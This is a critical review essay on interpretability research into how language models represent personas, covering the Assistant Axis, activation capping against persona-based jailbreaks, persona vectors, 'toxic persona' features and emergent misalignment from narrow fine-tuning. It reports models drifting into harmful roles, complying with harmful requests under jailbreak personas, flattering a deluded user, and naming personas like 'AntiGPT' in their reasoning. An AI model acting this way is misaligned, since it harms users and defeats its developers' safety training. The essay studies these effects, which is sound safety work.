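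The designed roles failed the test on answers to hazardous questions. They scored 0.912, almost the same as the 0.916 in the first row, but random groupings reached that score too often. About 7% of random groupings did as well, above the 2.5% limit the researchers had set. The p-value is 0.144 after correcting for running six tests.

The last row covers ten roles that Al Zami and colleagues added to a published set of fifteen after seeing the published set do badly on the hazardous questions. The additions raised the average score by 0.101. But adding random roles to random groupings raised it by at least as much about one time in six, so the gain may have little to do with which roles were added. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the designed roles, because random groupings start from lower scores and have more room to improve. All the groupings also come from a single draw of 35 roles.

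Passing four tests shows that the choice of roles matters, but not that the vector represents a deceptive character. A vector that contrasts flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics, with no deceptive roles, transferred slightly better than the deception vector when hazardous questions were excluded (0.936 compared with 0.917). The method also failed on Qwen2.5-72B, where the deception vector's transfer score was 0.453. The researchers then changed the prompts, which raised the share of replies in which Qwen stayed fully in role from 28% to 69%. The score rose only to 0.469, so failing to stay in role doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low score.

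### The main direction among 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* studies characters in general. It examines how a model's activations differ between characters, and where the default Assistant lies among them, in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive. They wrote five prompts for each role, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 replies per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the replies into full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still called itself an AI, and no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten replies. This left between 377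 and 463 role vectors per model. They also collected 1,200 replies from each model as its ordinary self.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Accounting for 70% of the variation among the role vectors took four directions in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama.

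Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end of the main direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the other. The roles' positions are similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant lies 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the other directions the researchers checked, it lies 27–50% of the way in.

The analysis used only the role vectors, so the ordinary Assistant could have landed in the middle of the main direction, as it does on most of the others, instead of at the end. The list of roles does affect the result, though. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most, and characters on a list that includes ghosts and leviathans vary a great deal in how much they resemble office workers. If the list had consisted of 275 office jobs, the main direction might have been different.

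For their other experiments the researchers used a mean difference, which they call the Assistant Axis:

a = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

Its cosine similarity with the main direction is above 0.71 at the middle layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for two random ones in a space of this size.)

A plausible rival explanation is that the axis separates plain explanatory prose from theatrical prose, since consultant characters write more like chatbots than ghost characters do. When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end, both wrote mystical, poetic text, which fits this explanation. The effects of moderate steering are harder to explain this way, because it can change who is speaking while the style stays plain. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally says it is Qwen, but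 after moderate steering it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

### Drift during conversations

Models also move along the axis when nobody steers them. The researchers had three other models pose as users and hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models did this, whichever model played the user.

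The researchers call this persona drift, though their analysis points to something less lasting than a slow change in character. They converted each user message into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and used these to predict where the next reply would lie on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position. In one conversation, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training) led Qwen to play a broker of insider information. A run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time.

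Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for a profile that stays stable, and a reading that depends so heavily on the last message seems more like a reflection of how the model is speaking at the moment. The evidence isn't decisive, because successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so the last one also carries information about earlier ones. A better test would be to send the same message at the end of a long emotional conversation and at the end of a long coding session. If the model represents a character that has drifted, its two replies should lie at different points on the axis.

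The axis also gives little information about which character has replaced the Assistant. The researchers gave models an opening turn in one of the 275 roles, then a harmful request. Models complied more often when their opening reply lay further from the Assistant end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). Angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons complied more often.

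### Activation capping

If leaving the Assistant end makes harm more likely, a developer could stop the model from leaving. The researchers' method, activation capping, changes the activations h at a layer according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis at that layer, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is a minimum. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 4, then min(4 − 10, 0) is −6, so the method adds 6v and the position becomes 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike ordinary steering, capping leaves the model alone as long as it stays within the normal range.

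The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 replies, roughly where the average default reply lies, and applied the cap at eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play somebody who would comply. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings by their results on the same tests, so the figures probably overstate the cap's performance slightly.

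They also replayed whole conversations. In one, a user comes to believe that Qwen is awakening and mentions that relatives are worried. Without the cap, Qwen replies, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it discusses AI consciousness more cautiously and nudges the user towards healthier behaviour. The user's lines were the same in both versions, though a real user might have answered the capped model differently.

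The researchers acknowledge that none of the three models was at the frontier or using step-by-step reasoning. They add that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that other models simulated all the users in the drift experiments. They call the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single linear direction "likely flawed", and note that some of its character may be in the network's parameters without showing up in the activations.

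### The axis in base models

*The Assistant Axis* reports that when Gemma's base model processed replies written by the post-trained version, the main directions in its activations were nearly identical to the post-trained model's. The paper takes this as a sign that the directions come from pretraining. But both models were reading the same text, in which a ghost sounds different from a consultant, and any model that reads English well would register such differences. The result is therefore weak evidence of inheritance, for the same reason that the success of emotion probes in base models is weak evidence.

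In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers took the axis from post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models' activations as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the Assistant end, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about spiritual or religious purposes. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned more traits like friendliness and kindness.

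This was a real test because the axis could have meant nothing to a base model, and the result supports the view that post-training uses material from pretraining. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful human personas. It may instead inherit something more general, such as a professional tone, which would also produce therapists and consultants because people in those jobs write that way. Therapists would appear under either account. If the axis inherits a kind of character, steering should also change what that character does later in a story, including in scenes where nobody speaks professionally.

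### One Assistant in 31 languages?

A vector that only tracked English wording should be useless in Spanish. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They also built a persona vector for the Assistant by a second recipe, which contrasts it with only five roles from the far end of the axis. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and compared each language's vectors with the English ones:

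| Average cosine similarity with English | High-resource (over 1% of pages) | Medium-resource (0.1–1%) | Low-resource (under 0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant Axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Persona vector | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |

All of these are far above the near-zero value expected for unrelated directions, so English vocabulary can't explain the axis. Style still might, since text written in a consultant's style can keep that style when translated.

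The paper's title stresses the differences between languages, which are larger than chance would produce. Two separate English runs gave axes with a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886, but the Swahili and English axes have a similarity of only 0.378. Qwen also played its roles less well in languages with little text online, staying fully in role in 38% of replies, compared with 82% in high-resource languages. The trend in similarity remained when Yoo and colleagues included every reply, in role or not, but this doesn't correct for the weaker role-play. Directions unrelated to personas, such as past against present tense, would make a useful comparison. If their similarity fell just as much, the result would reflect how Qwen handles Swahili rather than anything specific to its Assistant persona.

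The similarity between the Chinese and English axes is only 0.621. This is harder to explain by poor language skills, because there is plenty of Chinese text online and a Chinese company developed Qwen. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant is partly defined by following rules, perhaps because of training on politically sensitive topics. This is a guess, since they have no access to the training data.

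In all 30 other languages, the ordinary Assistant lies below the minimum that suits English. A developer who used the English minimum for capping in every language would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in those 30.

### What a role-playing model treats as true

When a model plays Charles Darwin, it may say that light travels through an invisible aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also represents such claims as true. They trained a probe on the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied it to claims now known to be false while the model played each of 15 historical characters. The characters would have believed some of these claims, like the one about the aether, and rejected others on similar topics.

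They rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also made the model assert each claim, challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
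| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but its probe scores for the character's false beliefs hardly changed, and it usually abandoned those beliefs when challenged. A prompt alone produced the identity every time, also with little change in the probe scores. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and then on its own reflections in character, changed the probe scores more. The misaligned model's row isn't strictly comparable with the other two because its scores are for different claims, and its +0.28 is for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities.

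The probe was trained on plain statements with no character attached, so it probably measures what the network itself represents as true. The small rise of 0.05 is therefore evidence that playing Darwin leaves the network's own knowledge mostly intact. This fits the picture of the model as an author, who can write Darwin's opinions without sharing them. The network may still represent what Darwin believed in a way the probe does not detect.

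Sturgeon and colleagues found a candidate in a second probe, which distinguished with 95% accuracy between beliefs of a character's era and falsehoods the character would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But they had Claude Opus 4.6 write the statements, and they asked it for superseded theories and common misconceptions in the first set and for things like invented historical events in the second. A text-only baseline might therefore tell the two sets apart nearly as well.

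The researchers also gave the model 32 biographical facts about a character without naming him or her. On Llama, this lowered the truth probe's raw scores for all kinds of statements, but less for what the character believed (by 0.50) than for what the character would have rejected (by 1.38). The difference, 0.88, suggests that the model partly takes on the character's view of the world. As controls, they used facts drawn from the other 14 characters, and encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects:

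| Facts in the prompt | Difference on Llama 3.3 70B | Difference on Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character's own biography | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Shuffled facts about other characters | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Text copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia-style text written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

On Llama, the shuffled facts reproduce about three quarters of the effect. They mix ancient Athens with Richard Nixon's America and could not describe any one person, so most of the effect does not require a particular character. A vaguer cue, such as a sense that the conversation concerns the past, is enough. The remaining quarter is statistically reliable and may come from the individual. On Qwen, only the matching biography produced a positive difference, which is better evidence for a character, though Qwen's results vary more from one character to the next. Sturgeon and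 colleagues write in their main results that the controls do not reproduce the effect, which is accurate for Qwen but too strong for Llama.

### Preferences that follow the persona

A character also has likes and dislikes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and used its choices to estimate how much it favours each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe to predict these values from the activations. For the default Assistant, the probe's predictions on new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the values estimated from the model's choices. The probe's direction is the one that becomes active for phishing emails under an evil persona in Beckmann and Butlin's example.

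They then applied the Assistant's probe, unchanged, to six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should correlate with another persona's preferences no better than the Assistant's own preferences do. The sadist's preferences correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so the probe's predictions for him should have correlated slightly negatively with his preferences, but they correlated at +0.243. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity of their preferences alone would explain.

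This baseline is well chosen because the rival account yields a definite prediction, and even the sign of that prediction is wrong. But the transfer is far from complete. Among the prompted personas, a transferred probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona it came from (0.67) than with those of the persona it was applied to (0.43). So different personas seem to share part of the mechanism for favouring a task, and each probe also reflects a good deal that is specific to its original persona.

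Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the text alone could explain their results. They had the model appear to carry out harmful tasks and matched harmless ones, then compared the probe's average scores. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the Assistant but 1.15 higher under the sadist. A separate text-reading model, trained to predict the same values from the same conversations, gave harmful tasks lower scores under both the Assistant (by 3.23) and the sadist (by 1.01), so this baseline does not account for the reversal. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed under the sadist but did not reverse.

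In a finer test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a particular subject. They then checked which of 50 tasks showed the largest difference in probe score between the two versions. On Gemma, it was the task matching that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons, compared with about 1 in 50 expected by chance. Both versions mention the subject, so shared words alone can't explain this result.

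They also looked for a common set of preferences underneath all the personas, which would be a problem for completeness, and found no clear sign of one. After they controlled for the two personas in each transfer, what remained of the probes' predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's.

Probes did not transfer between the Assistant and a sadist persona that researchers fine-tuned into Qwen-3.5-122B. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning builds a new set of preferences, while prompting only redirects the existing set. But a probe from ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did transfer to versions of that model with fine-tuned characters, and the main results for prompted personas come from Gemma. The failure might therefore be due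 to Qwen's size or design, or to this particular fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same sadist into Gemma and prompting him in Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

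## Changing activations: steering and removal

Steering and removal test whether a network uses the information a probe can detect. A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it to an ordinary model's activations produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it prevents the behaviour.

A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Salt is enough to make a soup salty, but a cook who leaves it out may still get a salty soup by using soy sauce. Likewise, a network may have several routes to the same bad behaviour, any of which is enough to produce it without the others.

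A direction can be both sufficient and necessary for a behavior without representing a character. Suppose a network stores a single number for how harmful the next few sentences should be, and no record of who is speaking. Raising the number makes its replies harmful, and holding it at zero keeps them harmless. An experiment that scores only harmfulness would give the same result for this network as for one that represents a villain, so it has almost no severity against this rival account, however large the effect. Representing a villain should involve more than general harmfulness, such as a particular kind of harm, a manner of speaking, and a link to one speaker rather than to everybody in the scene.

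### Persona vectors and the "toxic persona" feature

Chen and others (2025) applied the mean-difference method to traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these persona vectors produces the matching behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can also move a model along the same vectors. Marks and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that fine-tuning works like giving the model evidence about the Assistant. But a prompt and a training set could both raise a general tendency towards harm, so the overlap does not favour the character explanation over this one.

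Chen's group also broke the vectors down into sparse-autoencoder features. The evil vector contained features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all active on pretraining text illustrating them. This supports the claim that the vector consists of material from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the vector represents one person, because the features seem more like several kinds of nasty text.

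These vectors were sufficient, but there is some evidence that they were not necessary. Nadaf reports that when Chen's group penalised movement along a trait's direction during fine-tuning, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, rather than choosing traits beforehand. They steered ordinary GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

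Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effect, so the effect itself is unsurprising. Two later findings could have turned out differently. Subtracting the features from misaligned models reduced the misalignment, and the features responded to text about particular kinds of speaker. The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts to adopt a persona. GPT-4o steered with this feature answered like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature and interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits.

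The passages that most activate the feature fit its name only loosely. In one, two wartime airmen joke about firing at mansions. Another is a mocking history of Texas, and a third is a news report on an award for sexist remarks. The reporter is not a toxic character, so the feature may track callous speech regardless of who produces or quotes it.

Of the other nine features, six concern sarcasm or something similar, such as scathing reviews, and three concern fiction or narrative. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making more factual errors, whereas a satire feature does lead to errors. A single level of harm could not produce both patterns, so these results count against the simplest version of that rival explanation.

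The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini is more direct evidence for characters. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers. The resulting models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", and they mentioned such personas far more often than models rewarded for correct answers. If training had only made the models more harmful, we would not expect them to name a character, though they might do so by association, because jailbreak prompts on the web often put those names next to harmful replies.

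But sarcasm, fan fiction and scathing reviews are also genres. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to treat a conversation as satire, where terrible advice is normal, without giving it a particular character to play.

A follow-up study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives this explanation some support. It examines the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring the feature whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. This feature is most active on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. The other nine of the ten strongest features include ones for the answers in question-and-answer text, quotes in official announcements, formal documents and sad news. Formal documents and sad news are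 both sober in tone, but they have no obvious character in common.

For many of these features, adding the feature to a misaligned model restored good behaviour, but subtracting it from the original model produced little misalignment. Losing such a feature is therefore not sufficient for misalignment. When the researchers subtracted the assistant persona feature, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". If that feature does represent the Assistant, removing the Assistant does not by itself make the model misaligned.

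### Random directions and shuffled labels

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also compares its persona vectors with arbitrary ones. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They contrasted the activations for an evil Alex with those for a kind one, and did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour. In OLMo-3-7B, vectors that changed the model's behaviour appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the humour vector was much weaker than the others.

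At five checkpoints, they repeated the steering with two kinds of control vector:

1. For the random-direction control, they drew an arbitrary direction and added it at the same layer and with the same strength as the real vector.
2. For the label-shuffled control, they took the replies behind the real vector and flipped a coin for each one, to decide whether to change its label from "shows the trait" to "does not" or the reverse. They then recomputed the difference between the averages.

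Shuffled labels are the harder test, because the shuffled vector comes from the same text as the real one. Both kinds of control had effects near zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score slightly.

The researchers drew only three control vectors of each kind per setting. Even if 60% of arbitrary directions did as well as the real one, all three would fall short about 6% of the time (0.4³ ≈ 0.06). But the controls fell short for every trait and at every checkpoint where a real vector existed, so chance is a poor explanation.

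The controls don't rule out a general harm direction, which would also beat a random or shuffled vector. Neither does the scoring, because the judge model rated whether the whole continuation was evil, not whether Alex was. In one steered continuation, which the judge scored 91 out of 100 for evil, Alex's advice is "Kill them", and an old friend of the first victim then shoots him in the face. A direction that represented Alex as evil would have no obvious effect on the victim's friend, whereas a direction for harm would make everyone in the story more dangerous. One barely coherent continuation is weak evidence, but researchers could easily test for this difference by scoring Alex and the other characters separately.

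The researchers also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and short stories instead of descriptions. Any two of the three vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet steering with each one made the model more evil in the other formats. Several quite different directions can therefore produce evil text, so a successful steering experiment does not show that the researcher has found the direction the model normally uses.

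The random and shuffled vectors were applied to base checkpoints, so they do not test the claim that early vectors still work in the finished assistant. That claim also holds less well in a second model, Apertus-8B. Evil vectors taken from checkpoints before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

### From features to web documents

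A random feature that fine-tuning has also made more active is a stricter control than a random direction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used this control on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. Features that respond only to the subject, such as medicine, should become equally more active in both copies, so the difference between the copies is more likely to reflect the harm.

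From the features that differed most, they picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a role in misalignment, such as jailbreak personas, manipulation or mockery. Steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

They then steered each model with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had amplified most. For each feature they recorded the highest misalignment rate it reached while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, these rates averaged between 0.06% and 0.2% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen ones. It is therefore very unlikely that just any amplified feature would work as well as the chosen ones. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because Vetter and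 colleagues tried additional steering strengths on promising features. They give no random-feature figures for Gemma 3, the source of the 62%.

The features were chosen because their descriptions mentioned harm or manipulation, so they should beat random ones whether they represent characters or just harmful content. The variety of the effects is more informative. On the same question, one Gemma 2 feature led to "One world, one people, all worshipping me", another to rules about how men and women should behave, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation. These could be three characters (a would-be god, a moralist and an agitator) or three topics. Nobody has checked whether the first feature still produces the would-be god's personality when the model is asked for tax advice.

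The re-alignment results should make us more cautious about treating suppression as evidence for personas. Adding a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. If that feature can re-align the model, then a supposed persona feature would be quite likely to do so even if it had nothing to do with a persona.

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kinds of text that activate the features that cause misalignment. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by each feature's average activation. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 activated most on descriptions of villains, many others activated most on stories of domination and control, and features for sarcasm responded to mocking text on almost any topic. These results show what the features respond to now, but not how the models learned them.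 The models' training data are not public, so the researchers used a similar collection.

To test for a causal role, they fine-tuned three models on such documents, lightly cleaned and presented as the Assistant's replies. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Training on questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents gave 4.0% at the same settings, so both the villainous content and the form in which it was presented mattered.

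PSM can explain why the human-written documents failed to make the models misaligned, since an assistant who recites a story about a villain need not be a villain. But if the documents had succeeded, a supporter could have said that they taught the Assistant to speak like a villain. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against PSM. A better test would have people write the question-and-answer pairs, which would show whether the misalignment depended on the question-and-answer format or on the machine-written wording.

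### Two explanations of emergent misalignment

Most of these studies choose features by their effect on misalignment or by how much fine-tuning changed them. Nadaf chose the directions beforehand, then used them to test two explanations of why training a model on narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly.

On the inference account, bad training examples are evidence about their author. The model already represents what kind of author is writing and uses that representation on every subject, so when training on bad financial advice changes the presumed author, the model's behaviour changes on other subjects too. This account is close to PSM. On the accumulation account, training pushes the model along whatever directions help with the narrow task, without anything like an inference about the author. Some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour, which produces broad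 misalignment as a by-product.

Nadaf expected the accounts to disagree on three points. The inference account implies that the link between bad advice and broad misalignment exists before training, that broad misalignment will not form if the author representation is unavailable, and that the same amount of bad data does more damage when spread over several subjects. The third prediction follows because a person who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than one who gives it only about money.

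### Finding the directions before training

The extraction improves on the usual mean-difference recipe because both averages come from exactly the same words. It has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers a question under a neutral prompt.
2. The model reads that answer twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as careful. A check confirms that the tokens of the answer are identical both times.
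3. Nadaf averages the activations over the answer in each reading and subtracts one average from the other.
4. He repeats this for 12 questions and prompt pairs in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), and keeps the four main directions of difference for each subject.

Because the answers are identical, the directions can't be explained by different wording in the reckless text. But the prompts still differ in whether they describe the writer's guidance as "harmful" or "helpful". The directions may therefore reflect that the model has just read about harm, whether or not it attributes the harm to a writer.

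Each subject now has a subspace, a flat region spanned by four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. For two subspaces with perpendicular unit directions U₁ and U₂, the overlap is

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² ÷ 4

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size overlap by 4 ÷ 5,120, or about 0.00078, on average. The four subjects' subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.513, which is 657 times as much.

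Almost any consistent contrast between prompts would pass a comparison with random subspaces, which makes that number less impressive than it sounds. Nadaf built subspaces in the same way for contrasts of style (such as formal versus casual) and of topic. By the same formula, style overlaps across subjects by 0.801, about 1,025 times the random value, and topic by 0.455, about 580 times.

In his other, more useful comparison, he combined the four subjects into one persona subspace and measured how much of it lay inside the corresponding subspaces for style and topic. He found 18% inside style and 10% inside topic, both below the 30% limit he had set in advance. This rules out the explanation that the persona directions are merely a writing style, at least as he measured style. It does not rule out a general harm direction, which would also lie mostly outside style and topic, because he built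 no subspace for harm without a writer.

### Removing and adding the subspace

To remove the subspace during fine-tuning, Nadaf changed the activations h at three layers, for every token, according to

h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer. This deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. He fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with the deletion in place, then switched the deletion off and tested the model on other subjects. To test sufficiency, he added the main persona direction to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning.

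| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers in the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with nothing removed, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Stop the weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |
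| Add the main direction to the original model | 45.4% at the highest usable strength | 0.0% with a random direction of equal size |

Adding the direction produced no misalignment at 10% of the typical length of the activations, 5.6% at 20%, and 45.4% at 30%. At 30%, 98% of answers were still coherent, but at 50% hardly any were. Adding a random direction produced no misalignment. This difference and the steady rise are good evidence that the direction is sufficient for broad misalignment and that the effect is not general damage. Nadaf saved the direction before he trained anything, so he could not have chosen it because it worked.

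The random subspace is a weak control for the evidence of necessity, although that evidence looks even stronger. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space carry on average less than a tenth of a percent of the activations' squared length, so deleting them changes almost nothing. The persona subspace carries much more. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not delete a subspace that carries as much as the persona subspace but has no connection to personas. So one remaining rival explanation is that fine-tuning on bad advice fails whenever the model loses four directions that it uses heavily.

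He did test a more specific version of this rival explanation. The persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.565), so deleting the subspace might work by damaging the Assistant. When he deleted only the part of the subspace orthogonal to the axis, misalignment was still 0.0%.

Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model cut misalignment by only about a third. The subspace may therefore be necessary for misalignment to form but not for it to appear afterwards. Alternatively, removal at this later stage may be a weaker intervention.

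### What went against the inference account

The model trained without the subspace also lost the behaviour it had been trained on. Bad financial advice appeared in 90% of answers to financial questions after ordinary fine-tuning, but in none after fine-tuning with the subspace removed. Nadaf had required the figure to stay within five points of the original, so by his own standard the intervention failed to separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

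This weakens the test more than the paper's brief mention of it suggests. On the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a by-product of learning the narrow task, so that account also predicts 0.0% if the model never learned the task. The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% therefore has little severity as a test of the accumulation account, which it was meant to exclude.

Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser may be part of the disposition that spreads, in which case nothing could remove one and keep the other. This is plausible, but he offered the explanation after the result. He also accepts that the deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent bad characters, or any characters. He did not check whether this model could still write a villain on request.

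Another possibility is that the model learned the bad advice in a way that affects its answers only while the deletion is on, much as some inoculated models misbehave only when the training cue returns. He switched the deletion off before asking any questions, so he would have missed this. Asking the same questions with the deletion still on would be an easy way to settle it.

The educational control also counted against the inference account, which predicts less misalignment from insecure code written for a security course. The judge model found no less misalignment in the fine-tuning experiments, and intent made only a small difference to the first training step. When Nadaf shuffled the insecure answers so that they no longer matched the requests, the first step pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 1.6 times as strongly as it did with the original data. The inference account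 does not predict this, because code unrelated to the request looks like the work of a confused author rather than a malicious one.

The first step did predict which test questions would later shift towards misaligned answers (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80), and the prediction was as accurate after 20 steps as after 375. But a prediction from either data set worked almost as well for the other, so it mainly identifies questions where the model's answers are easy to shift. The existence of such questions is compatible with both accounts.

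A third prediction came from the strongest form of the inference account. If a persona direction changed who was speaking without changing what the model predicts, the model could move along it at almost no cost to its predictions. Nadaf looked for such a flat direction by changing the weights by an amount ε and measuring how far the predictions moved from the original ones:

L(ε) ≈ c · ε^β

The exponent β is ordinarily 2, so doubling the change quadruples the increase in loss. A larger β would mean that the loss is unusually flat near the starting point. β was 2.001 for the directions in which misaligned models' weights had changed and 2.002 for random directions. The method returned 4.00 for an artificial curve with β = 4, so it could have detected a flat direction. The total curvature of the loss was about seven times as large along the persona directions as along random ones.

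This refutes the flat-direction version of the account, but PSM should never have predicted flatness, because a change of speaker normally changes the next words. A pirate and a fact checker, for example, would usually continue the same text differently. A persona direction that did not affect prediction would also be useless to a network trained to predict.

The results on spreading bad data were mixed. Nadaf compared a model trained on a mixture of bad data from four subjects with a simple sum of four models, each trained on one subject with as much data as that subject had in the mixture. The mixture raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128 units, compared with 116 for the sum, which favours the inference account. But a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115, so only about a tenth of the increase was specific to bad data. The bad mixture's advantage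 over the sum was also well below the size he had specified in advance, and it reversed when he subtracted the change in the log-probability of good answers. The judge model rated 27% of the four-subject model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15% for the single-subject models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Nadaf concludes that narrow fine-tuning draws on an existing representation of the author, alongside a broad drift unrelated to intent. His injection experiment supports the claim that a direction sufficient for misalignment exists before fine-tuning. It does not establish that the direction represents an author. The result is also compatible with the accumulation account, since directions that affect behaviour on many subjects could exist before fine-tuning without representing anyone.

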